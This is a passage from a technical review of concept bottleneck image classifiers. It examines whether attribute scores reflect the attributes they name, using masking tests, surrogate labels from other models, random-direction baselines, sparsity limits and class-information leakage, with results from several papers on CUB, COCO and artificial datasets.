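| COCO, concept bottleneck model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic model | 0.024 | 0.008 |

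On CUB, hiding the right part had hardly more effect than hiding a wrong one. Raman and colleagues report a difference of 4.7% for the first model, which appears to be a relative figure; the absolute difference is 0.006. The result was much the same when they filled the masks with average pixel values instead of black, so the masks' colour doesn't explain it.

All the changes are small, probably in part because a bird lacks most of the 112 attributes, and hiding a part can barely lower a score that is already near zero. Raman and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test, which used only tail attributes that the model predicted with at least 75% confidence. They expected the confidence to fall towards 50% as they hid more of the tail, but even the largest masks did not change these predictions significantly. They conclude that the model infers the tail from other parts, such as the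 chest.

Because the labels are assigned by species, a photograph that cuts off a crow's tail may still carry the label "black tail". This encourages the model to guess the tail's color from the rest of the bird, and a chart that lists "black tail" as a reason would then be showing that guess.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic models, which represent each attribute as a distribution of vectors, because both reduce some locality problems. The table supports this only for the probabilistic model on COCO, where hiding the right object had three times the effect of hiding a wrong one. On CUB, the same model's scores barely changed whatever was hidden. A score for a bird's tail should stay the same when the wing is hidden, but it should change when the tail is hidden.

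A second test used artificial pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape in one position gave no clue to the shapes in the others. Every network learned to name the shapes perfectly. Raman and colleagues then searched for the pixel changes outside a position that would most alter the score for the shape inside it. On average, these changes moved scores by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the networks with seven layers. Shorter training, penalties on large weights and training on altered images didn't bring the average change below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

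The networks therefore used the wrong pixels even though nothing in the data favoured doing so. But the search can produce patterns that no camera would record, so the test is better evidence of what could change a score than of what does change it in ordinary photographs. Raman and colleagues therefore also looked for pairs of real images with the same label for an attribute but the largest difference in its score. Training on half the available combinations of attributes reduced this difference to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. This test also has a weakness, because two birds labelled "yellow belly" may correctly receive different scores if one has its back to the camera.

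More varied combinations help because correlated attributes let a model predict one from the others. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how well this can work. Suppose a model knows some attributes perfectly, and s of them serve as clues to another attribute. Each clue applies to at least a share β of the images and is wrong at most a share α of the time when it applies. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

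α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue applies, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each apply to 30% of images and are wrong 2% of the time, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.7^10, or about 5%. A predictor could therefore be 95% accurate on "black crown" without using any of the crown's pixels.

### Attribute scores learned from unlike images

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models often learn their attributes from a different set of images, and stripes on a cushion may not look like stripes on a bird. Schmalwasser and colleagues study what this does to the attribute layer, the part of the model that turns the frozen network's internal vector into attribute scores. In symbols, an attribute layer π is faithful in their sense if it minimises

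E[ L(π(f(x)), c) ]

Here x is an image from the task, c its true attributes, f(x) the network's internal vector, and L a measure of the error. E is the average over the task's images. A faithful layer outputs the expected value of each attribute for the image, which for a yes-or-no attribute is the probability that the attribute is present.

This definition doesn't require an attribute's score to come from the part of the image that shows the attribute. If a photograph cuts off the tail, the best estimate of its colour uses the rest of the bird, so a layer can be faithful in this sense and still fail the masking test. That may be acceptable if the chart is used to claim that the bird probably has a black tail, but not if it is used to claim that the picture shows one.

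Schmalwasser and colleagues ran their main experiment on Elements, a set of artificial images whose attributes are all known. Each task image shows one object, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. They trained attribute layers in several ways and classified the images with two class layers: one trained on the attribute scores as usual, and a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the attributes are right.

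| Training of the attribute layer | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the attribute | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the attribute | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns with the attribute | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
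| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained class layer is almost perfect in every row because it can adapt to whatever the scores measure. If the score named "striped" rises for dotted objects, the class layer gives it a positive weight for the dotted classes. Even random directions in the network's internal space can support accurate classification. The fixed rule can't adapt, so its accuracy falls when a score doesn't match its name. With abstract patterns, it gets only 21% of the classes right, although the attribute layer was 98% accurate on new patterns of the kind it was trained on.

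The attribute accuracies are a poor guide to these failures. The layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels has 85% attribute accuracy, but the fixed rule does hardly better with it than guessing, which would be right 2.8% of the time (1 in 36). Missed attributes could explain this. If each object has three of ten attributes (a shape, a colour and a texture), a layer that never detects anything would have 70% attribute accuracy but be useless for identifying the object.

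The second row shows the opposite, with 70% attribute accuracy but 99% under the fixed rule. The layer's learned direction for each attribute is almost the same as the true one (a cosine of 0.97). Probably the scores are in the right order but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" is in the wrong place. A user who saw only the attribute accuracies would prefer the Grounding DINO layer to this one.

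There is also a check for unlike training images that needs no attribute labels for the task:

1. Run the images used to learn the attribute, and the images to be classified, through the frozen network.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from their internal vectors.
3. Measure its error ε on images that it hasn't seen, and calculate d = 2(1 − 2ε).

d is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it separates the sets perfectly. A known result on transfer between data sets bounds the attribute error on the task by the error on the training set plus d/2, plus terms for sample size and for how well one rule can serve both sets. This bound is often useless because it is close to or above 1, the highest possible error rate. For example, when ε is 0.05, d/2 alone is 0.9.

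d did better at ranking training sets. Its correlation with the actual loss of attribute accuracy was more than 0.9 on Elements and more than 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden, a general collection of images with labels for parts, colours and textures. The second figure may be based on very few data points, since two collections give only four pairings, two of which pair a collection with itself.

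When Schmalwasser and colleagues paired different collections, they also took the images with the attribute from one collection and those without it from the other, to imitate users who lack labels for their own images. The attribute layer could then have learned to tell the collections apart instead of learning whether a bird's beak is visible, so anyone who can take both groups from the same source should do so. A high d can also be a false alarm, for example if the only difference between the sets is that one is blurrier.

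### Labels produced by another model

A surrogate label is an attribute label that another model produces for the task's own images. This avoids the problem of unlike images, but the attribute layer may learn the labelling model's mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out which mistakes do harm. Let c̃ be the surrogate label of an attribute, c the true label, ĉ the layer's prediction and f_j one of the network's features. For a linear layer trained to its optimum with a standard loss, the average of (ĉ − c̃) · f_j over the images is zero for every feature. Therefore

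average of (ĉ − c) · f_j = average of (c̃ − c) · f_j

The left side measures, up to a constant factor, how much changing the layer's weights could still reduce its error against the true labels. It is zero for every feature only if the surrogate labels are correct or their errors are uncorrelated with every feature.

In their example, the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose 40 of 100 training images show water, 10 of those also show a boat, and one feature is 1 for water and 0 otherwise. The model mislabels 30 images, all of which show water, so the average on the right is 0.3. The attribute layer will learn to score water under the name "boat", and more images of the same kind won't correct this.

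Random errors are different because the layer can average them out, but only if there are enough images and the errors affect fewer than half the labels. If chance flips 25% of the labels for "striped", striped objects have an average label of 0.75 and plain ones 0.25. Nothing in an image shows whether its label was flipped, so the layer learns roughly these averages, and a cut-off at 0.5 recovers the true attribute. In the experiment, the layer agreed with its noisy training labels 75% of the time and with the true labels 98% of the time. The flips are correlated with the attribute, since they can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, but they pull the scores towards the middle without changing their order.

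VLG-CBM gets its surrogate labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. Srivastava and colleagues train the model as follows:

1. A language model lists candidate attributes for each class.
2. For each training image, the program asks the detector to find the candidates for that image's class.
3. An attribute gets the label 1 if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. The program drops attributes that never get a box.
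4. The attribute layer learns to predict these labels from a frozen network. For some training examples, the program crops the image to a single box and keeps only that box's attribute as a label.
5. A sparse class layer learns to predict the class from the normalised attribute scores.

Srivastava and colleagues expect these labels to match the pictures better than CLIP's similarities because the detector, unlike CLIP, has to locate each attribute. CLIP's image and text vectors also tend to lie in different regions of the shared space. A detector should remove attributes that can't be seen, and the cropped images should make the scores depend less on the surroundings.

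The filter isn't reliable. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) list "a loud caw", "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the attributes that VLG-CBM kept for CUB. The detector must have drawn at least one confident box for each.

Less obviously, the labels from the second step contain information about the class. Suppose the language model lists "a red head" for the red-headed woodpecker but not for the house finch. The program never uses the detector to check finches for red heads, so every finch gets the label 0, even if its head is red. To reproduce these labels, the attribute layer has to tell woodpeckers from finches. The labels are still an improvement on the majority vote, because they vary between photographs of the same species.

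On Elements, VLG-CBM reaches 100% accuracy with a trained class layer and 4% with the fixed rule. The 4% figure shouldn't be applied to birds, because the detector, Grounding DINO, learned from natural images, and Elements shows geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Schmalwasser and colleagues blame this difference for the detector's failure to find most attributes, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. The result proves that a model can have perfect class accuracy and almost useless attribute scores, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with photographs.

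Schmalwasser and colleagues also checked the first 50 CUB attributes. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 (another image model) and Grounding DINO all had statistically significant correlations with the network's features, while random errors had almost none. So the harmful kind of error occurs with real birds too. However, a statistically significant correlation can still be too small to matter, and the researchers compared the labels with CUB's human annotations, which also contain errors.

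They suggest using the average correlation to choose between labelling models. On Elements it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the best choice by this measure. Under the fixed rule the order is reversed, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The differences in correlation are tiny, and the average does not measure how many labels are wrong. A user with enough true labels to calculate these correlations would do better to test the finished attribute scores directly.

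### Model labels compared with expert labels

Debole and colleagues tested how well labelling models can replace experts. They used the data sets Shapes3D (artificial 3D scenes), CelebA (photographs of celebrities with labels such as hair colour) and CUB. The labels came from CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. All three models used the experts' list of attributes, so a bad list from a language model can't explain the errors.

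Precision is the share of attributes labelled "present" that really are present, and recall is the share of present attributes that the labelling model finds. The table gives both, averaged over attributes and images.

| Precision / recall | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

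No labelling model did well on all three datasets. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did badly on Shapes3D because its artificial images differ from their training data, since the models can surely recognise ordinary colours and shapes. Grounding DINO had the same weakness on Elements.

The high figures for CUB are harder to interpret. Each question to LLaVA began with the image's class, which for CUB is the species. A model trained on enough information about birds could then answer from the name, and such answers would count as correct because CUB's labels describe species. If Grounding DINO was given only attributes of the right species, as in the original VLG-CBM, its 97% precision would be almost guaranteed. CLIP had a different advantage, because Debole and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each attribute to turn its vectors into yes-or-no labels.

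They then trained models on the labels. The next table gives each model's F1 score for the class and its average AUC for the attributes. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

| Class F1 / attribute AUC | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
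| Label-free model (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free model predicts the class about as well as the model with expert labels on all three data sets, but it does far worse on the attributes. On CelebA, where the class is the person's gender, every model trained on surrogate labels matches or beats the expert-trained model on the class but falls well short of it on the attributes. These results agree with the Elements experiment and extend its finding to photographs of real people and birds.

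The AUC figures look odd, however. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that images without an attribute usually score higher than images with it. It seems unlikely that so many scores are reversed, so the figures may be on a different scale from the usual AUC. The order of the models is probably still informative, but the figures aren't good evidence that the label-free model's scores are worse than guesses.

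VLG-CBM's figure on CUB is 0.79, much closer than any other model's to the expert-trained model's 0.91. This supports Srivastava and colleagues' argument for using a detector, though recognising the species raises both figures. On CelebA, VLG-CBM has the lowest attribute figure of all, so a labelling model that does well on one collection needs to be tested again on the next. Debole and colleagues chose a small LLaVA to save computing time and expect larger models to label better, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current large model could do.

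### Checking scores when no attribute labels exist

A user without attribute labels can make some. An explanation usually depends on a few attributes with large contributions, and only those need checking. For each one, the user could do the following:

1. Choose about 100 images from several classes, spread over the whole range of scores.
2. Ask someone to mark the attribute as visible, absent or out of view, without showing them the score or the class.
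3. Calculate the AUC for the visible and absent images, over the whole sample and within each class that has enough of both.
4. Look separately at the scores of images in which the attribute is out of view. If they are as high as those of images that show it, the score probably comes from something else.

A hundred images are enough to find serious faults. If the scores and the labels agree on 80 of them, the true rate of agreement is probably between 72% and 88%.

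Looking only at the highest-scoring images is a much weaker check. Srivastava and colleagues show the five CUB photographs with the highest scores for each of several attributes, and the pictures fit the names. But if a "red head" score actually detected red-headed woodpeckers, its top five images would also show red heads. Scoring images of other red-headed species, and of woodpeckers facing away from the camera, would show which of the two it measures.

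Comparing the labels from two models can reveal labelling errors with little effort. If the models disagree about an attribute on 20% of the images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. Agreement is less informative because both models may make the same mistake, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water.

The fixed-rule test doesn't need attribute labels for individual images either. For birds, the user can take each species' list of attributes from a field guide and assign each photograph to the species whose list best matches the scores. If the trained class layer gets 90% of photographs right and this matching gets 30%, then probably either many scores don't measure the attributes they name, or the lists leave out attributes that the trained layer uses. A good result is harder to interpret, because a model could pass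 by recognising the species and giving the scores that fit it, without detecting each attribute.

To check a score for a single disputed photograph, the user can draw a box around the relevant part by hand and cover it, then uncover it and cover an unrelated area of the same size. If "black tail" scores 0.9 in the original, 0.85 with the tail covered and 0.6 with the head covered, the score depends more on the head than on the tail.

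## Comparing the classifier with one whose attributes are random

Papers on concept bottleneck models usually report how often the model gets the class right. A high figure can look like evidence that the attributes work, because the class layer receives only the attribute scores and could hardly name the bird if those scores meant nothing. A user can test this reasoning by giving the classifier attributes that certainly mean nothing:

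1. Keep the trained network frozen. Count the numbers it produces for each image (its features, d) and the attributes in the classifier (k).
2. Replace the attribute layer with k random directions. For each direction, draw d numbers from a standard normal distribution and scale them so that the vector has length one.
3. Compute every image's scores along these directions, and normalise them as the original model does.
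4. Retrain only the class layer, with the same penalty and the same number of nonzero weights as before.
5. Compare the accuracy on new images with that of the original classifier and of the network without an attribute layer. Repeat this for several random draws.

If the random version is as accurate as the original, the original's accuracy is no evidence either way about whether its named attributes mean anything, since a model with perfect attribute scores might also be that accurate.

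The test suits models built on a frozen network. It is less suited to the joint models of Koh and colleagues, because the attribute labels have already shaped the features that the random directions would use.

### Why random attributes can be enough

Suppose a network produces only two features, z₁ and z₂, and its own classifier answers "gull" whenever z₁ − z₂ is positive. Two arbitrary mixtures of the features replace the attributes:

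a₁ = 3z₁ + z₂
a₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

A class layer trained on these scores can learn the weights 0.6 and −0.8. Since 0.6a₁ − 0.8a₂ equals z₁ − z₂, the layer then undoes the mixing and makes the same decisions as the network. If someone labels a₁ "webbed feet" and a₂ "chisel-shaped beak", the chart will show two sensible reasons whose contributions add up to the class score.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let z be the vector of d features, and let f(z) = w · z + b be any linear classifier on those features. Draw k random directions, and let the class layer copy f as well as it can from the k scores. The expected squared error of the copy, E(k), satisfies

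E(k) ≤ λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d
E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. For a network with 512 features, the bound works out as follows:

| Random attributes | 1 − k/d | Bound on the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | λ_max · ‖w‖² |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.5 · λ_max · ‖w‖² |
| 512 | 0 | 0 |

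In the proof, the k directions span a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space, and the class layer can reproduce the part of w that lies in it. Since every direction is equally likely to be drawn, this part contains k/d of w's squared length on average.

With 512 attributes, the scores keep all the information in the features. The result for k ≥ d holds for any 512 directions, random or not, as long as none is a linear combination of the others, so it also applies to named attributes. Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model for ImageNet has more than 4,500 attributes, while the network beneath it produces about 2,000 features. Without the penalty on its weights, the model's class layer could probably reproduce any linear classifier on those features, whatever the attributes were called.

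With 256 attributes, the bound falls by half, but accuracy can fall by much less because the bound treats the features as if they varied equally in every direction. Squared error is also stricter than accuracy, since an error in the class scores changes the classifier's answer only if it changes which class scores highest.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even fewer directions can suffice. The theorem assumes that the features vary in all d directions, but they may lie in a smaller subspace, as the points on a flat sheet of paper lie in two dimensions of a three-dimensional room. Each feature vector can then be written as Uz, where z now stands for a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix with d rows and m columns. If the rows of a matrix P are the random directions, the attribute scores are

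c = PUz

With at least m random directions, this equation can almost certainly be solved for z. The class layer can then recover the features and apply the network's own classifier to them in one linear step. If a network's 512 features lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 random attributes are enough to copy its classifier perfectly, although the earlier bound for k = 100 would still be at 80% of its maximum.

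Real features probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result about random projections. The number of directions needed to keep the distances between points nearly unchanged grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m, but only with the logarithm of d. A surface that curves more needs more directions, and the class layer may have to be nonlinear to recover the features. The result doesn't give a usable number for a particular network, and Schmalwasser and colleagues accept that some networks' features may not lie near such a surface.

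### Experiments with random words and random directions

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, ran the comparison on CUB with random words. They used a CLIP model with 512 features, scored each image by its similarity to a list of texts, and trained a linear class layer on the scores. This differs from the random descriptors that Roth and colleagues gave to an untrained classifier, because here the class layer can learn to exploit whatever the scores contain. The texts came from three sources:

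- GPT-3's attributes, such as "distinctive white throat".
- One to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary, such as "boy champagne" or "eight centered lobby heads".
- One to three random colours followed by "wings", such as "orange wings".

With 512 texts, the classifier was as accurate using random words as using GPT-3's attributes. Cutting the number to 256 had little effect on accuracy, but with 64 the accuracy using random words dropped sharply. The coloured-wing texts gave lower accuracy than random words when there were many texts and higher accuracy when there were few.

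Yan and colleagues suggest that random texts have nearly perpendicular vectors in CLIP, so that 512 of them preserve all the information in an image's features. The theorem has a weaker requirement, that the vectors be independent. The wing texts resemble one another, so 512 of them probably cover fewer directions than 512 random phrases. But they describe birds, which seems to help when the class layer has too few scores to reconstruct the features. Comparing accuracy can therefore provide evidence about meaning only when there are few attributes.

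Yan and colleagues then built LM4CV, which uses the class labels to select a small set of attributes from a large pool. With 32 attributes, it reached 60.27% accuracy on CUB. When they replaced the pool of bird attributes with one written for ImageNet's classes, it reached 60.41%. They present this as robustness to the choice of pool. ImageNet includes many birds, so the second pool must have contained some suitable attributes. But the result also fits a classifier whose accuracy depends on having useful directions and depends little on what their names describe.

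Schmalwasser and colleagues used random directions instead of random words. On CIFAR-100, they compared these directions with attributes from Broden's labelled images, the ConceptNet knowledge graph and GPT-3.5. They scored the attributes with the post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM methods, and froze the attribute layer before training the class layer. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy approached that of the network without an attribute layer. With equal numbers of attributes and random directions, the attributes were only marginally better. Results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and the artificial Elements images.

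They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the network's features from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added directions. This supports the explanation that the class layer does well because the scores preserve the features, but it doesn't prove that the class layer reconstructs them.

### Limiting the number of attributes per class

Srivastava and colleagues respond by comparing models only when each class depends on few attributes. Their measure, the number of effective concepts, is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

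NEC = (1/C) · Σ_i Σ_j 1{w_ij ≠ 0}, summed over the classes i and the attributes j

Here C is the number of classes, and 1{…} is 1 if the weight of attribute j for class i is nonzero and 0 otherwise. A classifier whose three classes use three, five and seven attributes has an NEC of 5. The paper compares accuracy at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five reasons, and also reports the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

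To reach a given NEC, they start with a penalty so strong that it removes nearly all the weights, then relax it in steps. They take the class layer whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until it matches exactly. The table gives the accuracy at an NEC of five. The first four columns use CLIP as the frozen network. The other two use ordinary networks trained on the data set in question, which LaBo and LM4CV don't support.

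| Accuracy at five (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | ImageNet, own network | CUB, own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 | 41.49 | 68.91 |
| LM4CV | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 | – | – |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 | – | – |
| Label-free model | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 | 60.30 | 53.51 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 | 73.15 | 75.79 |

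With CLIP, the limit on the number of attributes works as intended. Random directions are much less accurate than the label-free model and VLG-CBM when the limit is tight, and they recover when it is loosened. On CIFAR-100, the published averages imply that random directions average about 51% accuracy over the five limits from 10 to 30 attributes, 21 points more than with five attributes. VLG-CBM gains only about one point, so it hardly needs the extra attributes.

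LM4CV does worse than random directions in every column where it appears, but its task is harder than that of the other models. Its class layer gives every attribute a weight for every class, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five attributes in total to separate all 200 bird species. The other models can use a different five for each species, drawn from a list of hundreds. Yan and colleagues also report far higher figures for the same method, 31.67% on CUB with eight attributes and 48.55% with sixteen, whereas Srivastava and colleagues give an average of 15.25% over the levels from 5 to 30. The two groups used different CLIP models, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

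The most surprising result is in the last column, where random directions in a network trained on CUB reach 68.91%. That is 15 points above the label-free model and only eight below the network without an attribute layer (76.70%). Srivastava and colleagues write that a limit of five makes random directions much less accurate and so controls leakage. Their description fits the CLIP columns but not this one.

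There are at least two likely causes. First, the limit of five weights applies to each class separately, so the class layer has 1,000 weights across the 200 species, enough to use all 512 random directions somewhere. Second, training selects the directions. Five directions chosen at random from a 512-dimensional space capture about 1% (5/512) of the squared length of w, the vector that the class layer approximates. By a rough calculation, the best five of the 512 capture about 8%, and more if the features lie in a smaller subspace. That may be enough for a network that has already learned to separate the 200 species.

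The same tendency appears on ImageNet, where random directions get 41.49% with a network trained on ImageNet and 18.04% with CLIP. A user therefore can't take the random baseline from a paper that used a different network. On CUB, VLG-CBM's lead over random directions is 35 points with one network and 7 with another.

Published figures "at five" aren't all comparable either. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures accuracy at several penalty strengths and interpolates to estimate accuracy at exactly five, instead of deleting weights. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at an NEC of about 30. Using 30 attributes per class makes it much easier for the class layer to reconstruct the features, and 30 reasons are too many to inspect for every decision.

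### What a limit of five leaves open

Limiting the number of weights makes explanations shorter, so a chart with five bars leaves out little. But the limit applies to the average across classes. Srivastava and colleagues find that most classes in their CUB and Places365 models have around five weights, but a few use more. The count also treats a tiny weight the same as a large one.

The limit can't ensure that the scores measure the attributes they are named after. For example, a bird classifier could have 200 attributes, each of which actually detects one species. The score named "black wings" might be high for bobolinks and low for everything else, including crows. Each species needs only one attribute, so the NEC is 1. This classifier can be as accurate as the network beneath it and will be much more accurate than one that uses random directions, even though hardly any of its attributes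 match their names.

Beating the random baseline shows only that the attribute layer has learned something useful for telling the classes apart. VLG-CBM's nearly constant accuracy on CUB (75.79% at five attributes per class and 75.82% on average) could come from well-chosen attributes or from scores that partly detect species. The second is a concern because VLG-CBM's attribute labels depend on each image's class, which De Santis and colleagues report still causes leakage.

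De Santis and colleagues label attributes image by image in their own model, rather than class by class. The model starts with directions that a trained network already uses. A language model that accepts images names each direction from examples, then marks whether the named attribute is present in up to about 1,000 images drawn from across the classes. They report higher accuracy than earlier models at matched sparsity. But the directions come from a network trained to predict the classes, so some may still detect species rather than the attributes they are named after. The separate labelling step reduces this risk only if the labels are accurate and the images include other species that have the attribute.

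Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, point out that it is harder to limit the number of attributes on harder tasks, which inevitably need more of them. They replace the single class layer with a decision tree. Each branching point uses its own small set of attributes to choose between groups of classes, so attributes of vehicles, for example, have little influence on a decision between two kinds of cat. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned constant for that class. They report that the tree reduces the accuracy obtainable from random attributes, while the model remains as accurate as ordinary concept bottleneck models. The tree restricts which scores can affect a decision, but it does not constrain what those scores measure.

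Low accuracy is as hard to interpret as high accuracy. The label-free model was less accurate on CUB than random directions, but this doesn't prove that its scores are wrong. A score that really measured "a yellow head" would be about the same for all yellow-headed species, while a random mixture of features might happen to separate them.

Classifiers that use human attribute labels suggest how much accuracy to expect from the attributes themselves. Saralajew and colleagues trained several on the CUB annotations for individual photographs, and the best identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Yan and colleagues reached 47.38% with all 312 human labels, slightly less than with sixteen of their own CLIP-scored attributes. They attribute this to noise in the human labels, which is plausible because a single annotator marked each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues accordingly treat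 their figure as the centre of a range, not as an upper limit. Yes-or-no labels also omit gradations that continuous scores can record, such as how yellow a head is. But those gradations can also carry information about the species, so a classifier whose scores expressed only the annotated attributes might well score below the 68.91% reached with random directions.

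## Detecting class information hidden in the scores

An attribute score can be accurate for its attribute and still carry extra information about the class, beyond what the attribute itself provides. A trained class layer can use this leakage, and its effect then appears in the chart under the attribute's name.

Suppose that classes A and B are equally common, and that half the images in each class show stripes. A model gives these scores for "striped":

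| | Striped image | Plain image |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Class B | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A cut-off at 0.5 separates the striped images from the plain ones without error, so the AUC is 1, both overall and within each class. A user who compared the scores with attribute labels would therefore find nothing wrong. But each of the four values occurs in only one class, so the score alone identifies the class. Knowing whether the image really shows stripes wouldn't help identify the class, because stripes are equally common in both.

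Mutual information puts a number on this. It is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a)

Here y is the class, H(y) is the uncertainty about the class in bits, and H(y | a) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone learns a. With two equally common classes, H(y) is 1 bit. Learning the true attribute removes none of this uncertainty, so its mutual information with the class is 0 bits, while learning the score removes all of it, so the score's mutual information is 1 bit. A score leaks if it has more mutual information with the class than the true attribute does.

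A linear class layer couldn't recover the whole bit from this one score. It can only put one class above a cut-off and the other below it, and the values alternate between A and B as they rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The best cut-off gets 75% of the images right. Another score can make the rest available. Suppose "plain coat" scores exactly 1 for plain images and 0 for striped ones. Then

striped + 0.5 × plain coat

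equals 0.6 for every image of class A and 0.9 for every image of class B, so a linear layer can separate the classes perfectly. The chart would present the animal's coat as the reason, although the two coats are equally common in both classes.

The definition compares a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, so it can also count real variation in an attribute as leakage. If class B has bolder stripes, the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 might reflect their boldness. But boldness wouldn't explain the difference between the plain images.

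### Irrelevant and missing attributes

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that class information can leak through scores for attributes that are useless for the task. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then they froze it and trained another network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true answer for both attributes was always "no". Half of the remaining digits were even, so a classifier given the true answers could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The network given the scores reached 69%.

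The scoring network had never been trained to tell odd digits from even ones, so leakage doesn't require joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute it to the network's confidence score, which depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". That distance varies even among images that are clearly not a 4. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Random attributes carried similar information, and the leakage grew with their number, which fits the results for random attribute layers.

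Leaving out an attribute the task needs makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent random numbers. The attributes were whether each number is positive, and the class was whether at least two of them are. If a model has only two of the attributes, they determine the class when they agree but leave both classes equally likely when they differ, which happens half the time. The two true attributes therefore supply 0.5 of the 1 bit needed to determine the class. A network that received their true values had an AUC of 0.875 for the class, the most these values allow. A jointly trained model with only two attribute scores had an AUC of 0.999. Each of the two scores also predicted the missing attribute, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

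They also gave a model a spare score without a label, hoping it would capture the missing attribute. It didn't do so consistently, and it sometimes contained information about the two named attributes too. The leakage also distorted the apparent reasons for the model's decisions. All three attributes count equally in the true rule, but the trained class layer made the first one look more important than it was.

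*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports a later experiment on Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes that each show one of four shapes in a coloured room. The class was the shape, and the only attributes were the object's colour and size. A model that passed only yes-or-no answers about these attributes to its class layer named the shape correctly about 30% of the time, hardly better than guessing. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got every attribute and every shape right. A chart explaining that model's decisions could only list colour and size, such as red and large, as the reasons for calling an object a cube.

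### How leakage arises in training

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so these two attributes don't distinguish them. But a network that recognises a cat can score "fur" slightly above "tail", and score "tail" slightly above "fur" for a dog.

Some invented numbers show why training favours this. Suppose that both attributes would otherwise score 0.92 for every cat and dog. The network changes the scores to 0.93 for fur and 0.91 for tail if it sees a cat, and swaps them if it sees a dog. The usual penalty for errors in the attributes (the negative logarithm of each correct answer's probability) rises only from 0.1668 to 0.1669 per image. If the margin of cat over dog is

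50 × fur − 50 × tail

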